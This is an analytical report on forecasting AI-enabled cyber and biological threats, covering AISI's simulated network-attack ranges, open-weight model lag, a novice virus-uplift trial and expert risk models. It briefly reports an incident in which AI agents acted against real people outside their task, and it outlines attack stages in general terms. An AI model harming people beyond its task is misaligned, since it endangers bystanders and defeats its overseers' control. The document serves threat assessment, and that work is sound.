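In its November tests, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is work that a computer can't easily mark. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of hacking is easy to check, such as whether a password works. Choosing a valuable target or judging whether a defender has noticed the attack is more like the design work that models did badly.

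### A simulated attack on a company

AISI's timed tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also measures whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network. The model has to complete 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally taking sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. The model has ordinary hacking software and up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the set-up condenses earlier material so that long attempts can continue.

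AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete it, in three of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still be at least three successes ahead about one time in eight. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of 10 attempts. That range involves industrial control systems, and the earlier version had got stuck in the range's office network.

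A small gain in reliability can greatly increase the share of attacks a model completes. If all 32 steps had to succeed and each had the same independent chance of success, a model that was 96.3% reliable at each step would complete the attack 30% of the time, and one that was 98.4% reliable would complete it 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step, but a projection based on completed attacks would probably be even less steady than one based on task horizons.

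The simulation was also easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, which had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, and it faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. But results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might have done better.

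### Results since October 2026

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that the range has stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. The models had to take control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research department. To do this, they ran experiments, devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

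| Range and date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No completions |
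| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The count for GPT-6 Astra excludes one run that an unrelated technical fault cut short, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The five hours reported in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. A task horizon would not reflect this fall in cost, because both models succeed at the same task.

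The test also had flaws that helped the models. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. Help Net Security adds that the range's machines had automatic protection but nobody was watching for intruders, that an important Windows defence was off, and that AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as writing that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

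Going from no completions to a perfect record makes the improvement look more abrupt than it probably was. Each range is a single task, so a model that almost solves it scores the same as one that makes no progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges of varying difficulty and reports a less abrupt but still very large gain. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category.

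AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This was one forecast, and AISI published no probability for it. But few people have better data than AISI on how well AI systems hack, and its forecast was wrong even though it covered only a period of months.

### What could slow or speed up the trend

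The formula assumes a constant doubling time for two years. If task length doubled every 4.7 months in the first year and every eight months in the second, tasks would end up about 17 times as long, rather than 34 times. If the doubling time instead halved after the first year, they would be about 200 times as long. An analyst who expects a change of pace therefore has to say when it will come and how large it will be.

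A shortage of computing power or electricity could slow progress, since companies have made much of it by training and running models on a larger scale. METR looked for such limits during an investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, which covers only half of a two-year forecast.

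Companies can also pause training deliberately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on 28 August 2026 the company restarted a large training run that it had paused after introducing new safety and security requirements. Short pauses have little effect on a two-year projection. With a 4.7-month doubling time, losing one month reduces two-year growth from 34-fold to 30-fold, and losing three months reduces it to 22-fold. A long pause by every leading company would matter far more, but a trend line cannot show how likely that is.

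A gap in AISI's test results can be mistaken for a plateau in AI capabilities. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident, reported in August, in which AI agents acted against real people outside their task. It was able to resume most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Models kept improving in the meantime.

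Progress also appears to be accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

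OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024. The two companies may be accelerating at different rates or measuring different things, but either way it would be premature to build a doubling of pace into a national forecast.

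### Whether forecasts should cover less time

Faster growth gives governments a reason to forecast over shorter periods. When the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, a two-year forecast covered three doublings. Three doublings take 14 months at 4.7 months per doubling, and 11 months at METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. If the doubling time is uncertain by the same percentage in each case, forecasts would have to be this short to be as precise about AI capability as the two-year forecast was.

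Threat forecasts, however, usually concern whether something will happen by a given date, and faster growth can make that easier to predict. Suppose an attack requires a task horizon 16 times today's, or four doublings. At eight months per doubling, the capability arrives in 32 months, and a 25% error in the doubling time moves that date by eight months. At four months per doubling, it arrives in 16 months, and the same error moves the date by only four months. This calculation works only if analysts know what task horizon the attack requires, which tests so far have not established.

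The same example shows the danger of shortening the forecast. Under AISI's November 2025 estimate, the capability would arrive after a two-year forecast ends. Under its February 2026 estimate, it would arrive in 19 months, within the two years. A government that had responded to the faster growth by forecasting only 11 or 14 months ahead would have left out the attack just as it became relevant to a two-year plan.

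It makes more sense to keep the two-year period and revise the forecast more often. The shorter of the two gaps between NCSC's AI assessments was 16 months. If task horizons double every eight months, they grow about fourfold in that time. If they double every 4.7 months, they grow more than tenfold, and NCSC would need to publish about every nine months to limit growth between editions to fourfold.

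NCSC has in effect begun to do both. Its November 2026 assessment looks ahead to 2028, and Haigh's post on the Zero Energy results followed within a month. Engadget reports that NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. By that standard, its own May 2025 assessment was outdated before the end of the period it covered.

Readers may stop paying attention to frequent updates if each one repeats the same advice, as Haigh acknowledged his did. But some of his advice was about how quickly to act, such as fixing flaws "within hours, not days", and an organisation that takes a week to install patches needs to know when that has become too slow.

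NCSC could also publish the doubling time behind its projections, with a fairly narrow estimate for the next six months and a wide range for two years. Estimates based on doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months differ by a factor of 1.4 after six months and more than 4 after 24 months. Readers could then recalculate the range when AISI published a new doubling time, instead of waiting for the next assessment.

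## Linking capability to threat through trials and risk models

In AISI's hardest test, GPT-6 Astra took over the research department of a fictional company, which caused no real harm. For a similar attack to cause harm in practice, an attacker must have access to a similar model, and the model must help them more than the tools they already use. The attack must then get past real defences and do damage. A threat forecast needs an estimate for each of these steps, and a test score does not directly provide those estimates.

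Analysts can combine the steps in one equation:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × damage per success

Access and intent mainly affect the number of attempts. Uplift can increase any of the three terms, because AI may let attackers try more often, succeed more often or take on richer targets. Good defences lower the probability of success, and tested backups reduce the damage.

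### One test result, two outcomes

In this invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from companies. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim £500,000, so the expected harm is £10 million a year. To succeed, they have to get into the network, spread through it unnoticed and persuade the company to pay. Then a new AI model raises the best score on a test of breaking into computers from 30% to 60%.

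Suppose the criminals could already get in 80% of the time because they buy stolen passwords. Once in, they spread unnoticed only 5% of the time, and half of those victims pay, which gives the 2% success rate (0.80 × 0.05 × 0.50). The new model raises their chance of getting in to 88%, which raises their success rate to 2.2% and the expected harm to £11 million.

Suppose instead that the attackers got in only 5% of the time but then spread unnoticed 80% of the time. Half of the victims pay, so the success rate is again 2%. The new model raises the attackers' chance of getting in to 20%, which raises their success rate to 8%. Because the crime now pays better, more people take it up, and the number of attempts triples.

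| | Before | After, if getting in was easy | After, if getting in was hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of getting in | 80% or 5% | 88% | 20% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.2% | 8% |
| Damage per success | £500,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Expected harm a year | £10 million | £11 million | £120 million |

The same improvement on the test raises harm by 10% in one case and multiplies it by twelve in the other. The size of the increase depends on what was stopping criminals before and how many more criminals join in. An agency that investigates real attacks is better placed to know both than the people who run the test.

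Expected harm is also an average, so it can be the same for very different dangers. Twenty thefts of £500,000 a year have the same expected harm as a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a £10 billion disaster, but a government would prepare for them differently.

### When attackers get the best models

An attacker can try to get around the safeguards on an advanced closed model, which its developer runs and monitors, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

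The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a narrow skill. On these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind on whole attacks than on single skills, although AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

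With a lag of four to seven months, by the end of a two-year forecast open-weight models should match anything the best closed model could do by about month 17. Only advances from the last few months are likely to still be behind a company's safeguards. An analyst who assumes that attackers will have to get past those safeguards will therefore be wrong about most of the period's advances.

Open-weight models can lag closed models by fewer months without narrowing the gap in capability. When the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete was doubling every eight months, a lag of six to ten months meant that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months gives a ratio of 1.8 to 2.8. By this rough calculation, the gap in capability stayed about the same or grew slightly.

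AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, they would do so between August and November. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July. The British and American institutes judged it significantly weaker than the newest closed models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder reported that it nevertheless beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Kimi K3's weaker results are consistent with the estimated lag, since it came out only three months after the April models.

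Cost is unlikely to keep attackers away from open-weight models. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the attack, but some criminals may prefer it because they could make about 70 times as many attempts as with Opus for the same money.

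### A trial of uplift in the laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people and not to others, then compare what they achieve. The largest published laboratory trial of this kind was in biology, where AI test scores had become alarming. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But it was unclear whether such a model would enable a novice to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

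*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

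Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

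The result is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that about 40% of the AI group, or 31 people, would complete the core sequence, but only four did.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduction of about a quarter, though they put the chance of some benefit at about 86%. This estimate deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers chose the method after seeing the results.

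Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them successfully grew cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. AI seems to have helped people start tasks and make progress, but not complete the hardest ones. On one of those, the models often recommended the wrong materials.

People who used AI more did not do better, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This may be because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The participants may also not have known how to use the models well, since they had only four hours of training and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. If so, more practised users would gain more from the same models.

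The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. It was harder in others, because a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people. It also measured the average effect on ordinary volunteers, most of them undergraduates, whereas the danger comes from the few people who are unusually able and persistent. The trial could not show whether AI helps them more, because only nine participants finished the core sequence.

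The trial provides an estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices, which is one input to a threat forecast. It doesn't measure how many people want to carry out an attack, or how much AI helps trained biologists, who need less help to become dangerous.

### Newer models and work on a computer

Uplift seems to be much larger when people can do the whole task on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the laboratory trial with a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The results are not directly comparable, because the study measured the accuracy of answers and the trial measured success at physical work. But hacking doesn't involve physical work such as keeping cells alive, so the practical difficulties that held back the laboratory novices are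 little reason to expect low uplift in hacking.

There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The nearest substitute is a small trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November. Novices used either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3 to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Assessors checked the plans for 14 features that a workable plan would need, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

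Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gave novices material uplift. It also acknowledged that the sample was small and that one result was an outlier, so the trial is better read as inconclusive than as evidence of no effect. The trial mainly tested whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3. That comparison can help a company decide whether its release would add to the danger, but two equally helpful models can both be dangerous. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

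Until such trials produce results, a set of forecasts is the best guide to what they might find. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the 2025 trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, although the groups of forecasters were small.

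In the 2022 tournament, forecasters had made the opposite mistake, underestimating how well AI would score on tests. People can underestimate what a model can do and still overestimate what a novice will achieve with it, so an analyst should ask about the two separately. After learning the trial's results, its forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030.

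### From capability to the risk of an epidemic

No trial can measure how often someone will try to cause an epidemic, so researchers ask experts to estimate the whole chain of events. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain levels of capability.

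The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

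Later forecasts don't support the conclusion that the risk had risen to 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters later in 2025, after o3's result, the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups of forecasters were different and the later survey defined the outbreak slightly more broadly. But it suggests that when people imagine AI passing a difficult test, they may also imagine a more dangerous world than the one in which it actually passes. An agency that uses conditional forecasts should ask the experts again once the condition is met.

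The follow-up survey also shows how experts convert uplift into risk, because Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters what they would believe if a future trial produced higher success rates.

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median risk of a major outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Making novices five times as successful only about doubles the estimated risk. The three estimates lie close to a straight line, with each extra ten percentage points of success adding about 0.2 percentage points of risk. Extending that line to zero success gives a risk of about 0.2%, so the forecasters seem to think that most of today's risk does not come from novices using AI. That makes sense, because their definition includes laboratory accidents, and trained scientists can also cause outbreaks.

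In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered only attacks by individuals or very small groups. He estimated in turn how many people could make a suitable virus, how many of those would evade the authorities, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. In his main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack.

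The number of people capable of an attack rises about elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained laboratory biologists. Righetti's calculation uses an estimate that three in ten million of those biologists would try each year. Nobody can observe a rate that low directly, which is one reason his 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers gave a median estimate of 0.6% for the same scenario.

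In the laboratory trial, the AI group's success rate was more than 13 percentage points higher for growing cells but no higher for the core sequence, which was simpler than making influenza. Mid-2025 models therefore do not appear to have met Righetti's condition. The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti helped run both the trial and the 2025 expert survey.

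In the survey by Williams and colleagues, experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. The fuller version of these safeguards included keeping the most advanced models closed. That is difficult to reconcile with open-weight models trailing closed ones by a few months, at least if biology follows the same pattern as hacking.

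Two years of events will provide very little evidence about which figure is right. Over that period, a yearly risk of 0.3% means a 99.4% chance of no such epidemic, and a yearly risk of 1.5% means a 97% chance. An observer who initially thought both figures equally likely to be right would, after two years without an epidemic, give the lower one only a 50.6% chance. The difference still matters for planning. British analysts would call both risks a "remote chance", but the lower one would score 2 and the higher one 3 on the National Risk Register's scale for malicious threats.

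### Models of cyber misuse

Cyber attacks are common enough to provide real data for some steps in a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Murray and Quarks of the research organisation SaferAI and colleagues, uses such data to model nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does.

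The team first used past incidents and reports by police, governments and security companies to estimate the loss without useful AI. They then divided each attack into stages and assumed that every stage had to succeed, as in the invented example above. Next, they asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task on one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, and the team drew many random values from those ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

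The expert estimates were hard to get. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cyber security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for just one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, then discuss them with the others and revise them. For the remaining risk models, the team used estimates from an AI model that was given five different expert personas.

The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, than about the chance of success at each stage, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI capability in question increased. Some judged their own uncertainty poorly, giving narrow ranges even when their answers were far from the group's average. One estimated that a risk factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

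The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each 70% lower, the expected loss is 37 times lower. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

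*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report of a 2026 workshop, considers who should make such estimates. Specialists seldom know AI development as well as their own field, there are few of them, and their time is expensive. The workshop's participants saw promise in simulated experts because their answers often correlate closely with those of human experts. But a high correlation means only that the two sets of estimates rise and fall together. Every estimate in one set can still be ten times too low, which matters a great deal if the result is an amount of money.

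In seven of the nine models, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected loss. It reduced the expected loss in the other two, which covered espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' rationale, that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers, is plausible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which left out rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average. The apparent reduction is therefore at least partly a product of the method.

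The largest increase was for phishing, where the benchmarks were least relevant. Phishing depends on deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests deception, so the experts had to guess from a model's hacking ability how well it would write a fraudulent email.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The disagreements among specialists are more useful because they show which information would help most. Specialists broadly agree on how AI affects the stages of an attack, but not on how many attackers there are or how often they try. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence on both than any outside researcher, so NCSC could improve a model like this without sharing its sources.

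An analyst could also use the same risk models to help forecast threats two years ahead, by estimating what AI will score on the benchmarks by then and calculating the expected loss from that score. However, AI is quickly approaching the maximum score. For Cybench, the study based its "current" level on a task completed by a model that solved 55% of the benchmark's tasks, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 82%. Once AI solves every task, the risk models can't estimate the effect of further progress. They also hold defences constant, so they would overestimate the loss if companies used AI to protect themselves.

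### What developers' capability levels mean

AI companies usually decide on safeguards by defining levels of dangerous capability in advance and committing to stronger protection when a model reaches one, without estimating expected harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cyber security. A model is "High" if it could remove existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

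Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons depend on who gets help and what they could make. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help better-resourced teams with expert support to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. These definitions are closer to uplift than OpenAI's cyber levels are, which mostly describe what the model can do by itself.

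Companies sometimes apply the safeguards for a capability level before they know that a model has reached it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent that July, both because of biological risks. A company may release several models in the time it takes to run a laboratory trial, and computer-based tests may not be able to rule out serious uplift. The safeguards block some harmless requests, but without them a model that has reached the level may help someone cause a catastrophe.

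A "High" rating can mean that a model has a capability or that its developer could not rule it out. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it makes the ratings harder to use as evidence of what models can do. The forecasters who gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological rating to "High" in 2025 were therefore predicting the company's caution as well as its models' abilities.

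None of the levels measures the probability of an attack, because their definitions leave out how many people will try and how well their targets will be defended. A "Critical" model that only a few vetted testers can use may add less to expected harm than a "High" model that anyone can download. If companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, the harm falls even though the model's rating stays the same. Murray and colleagues make the related criticism that a company can't know how much its safeguards reduce risk if it never measures that risk.

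Righetti tried to connect the two approaches by comparing his results with $100 billion of damage, the figure he uses for OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". His main scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly that amount. But this is an average. In about 99 out of 100 possible years, no such epidemic would happen, and in the remaining one the damage would be far greater than $100 billion.

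The date of a new rating may be its most useful feature for a two-year forecast. If a company announces in month six that a closed model has reached a new cyber level, open-weight models could match it between months 10 and 13, based on AISI's estimate of the lag. That would leave at least 11 months of the forecast for analysts to consider who might download such a model and what they would attack.
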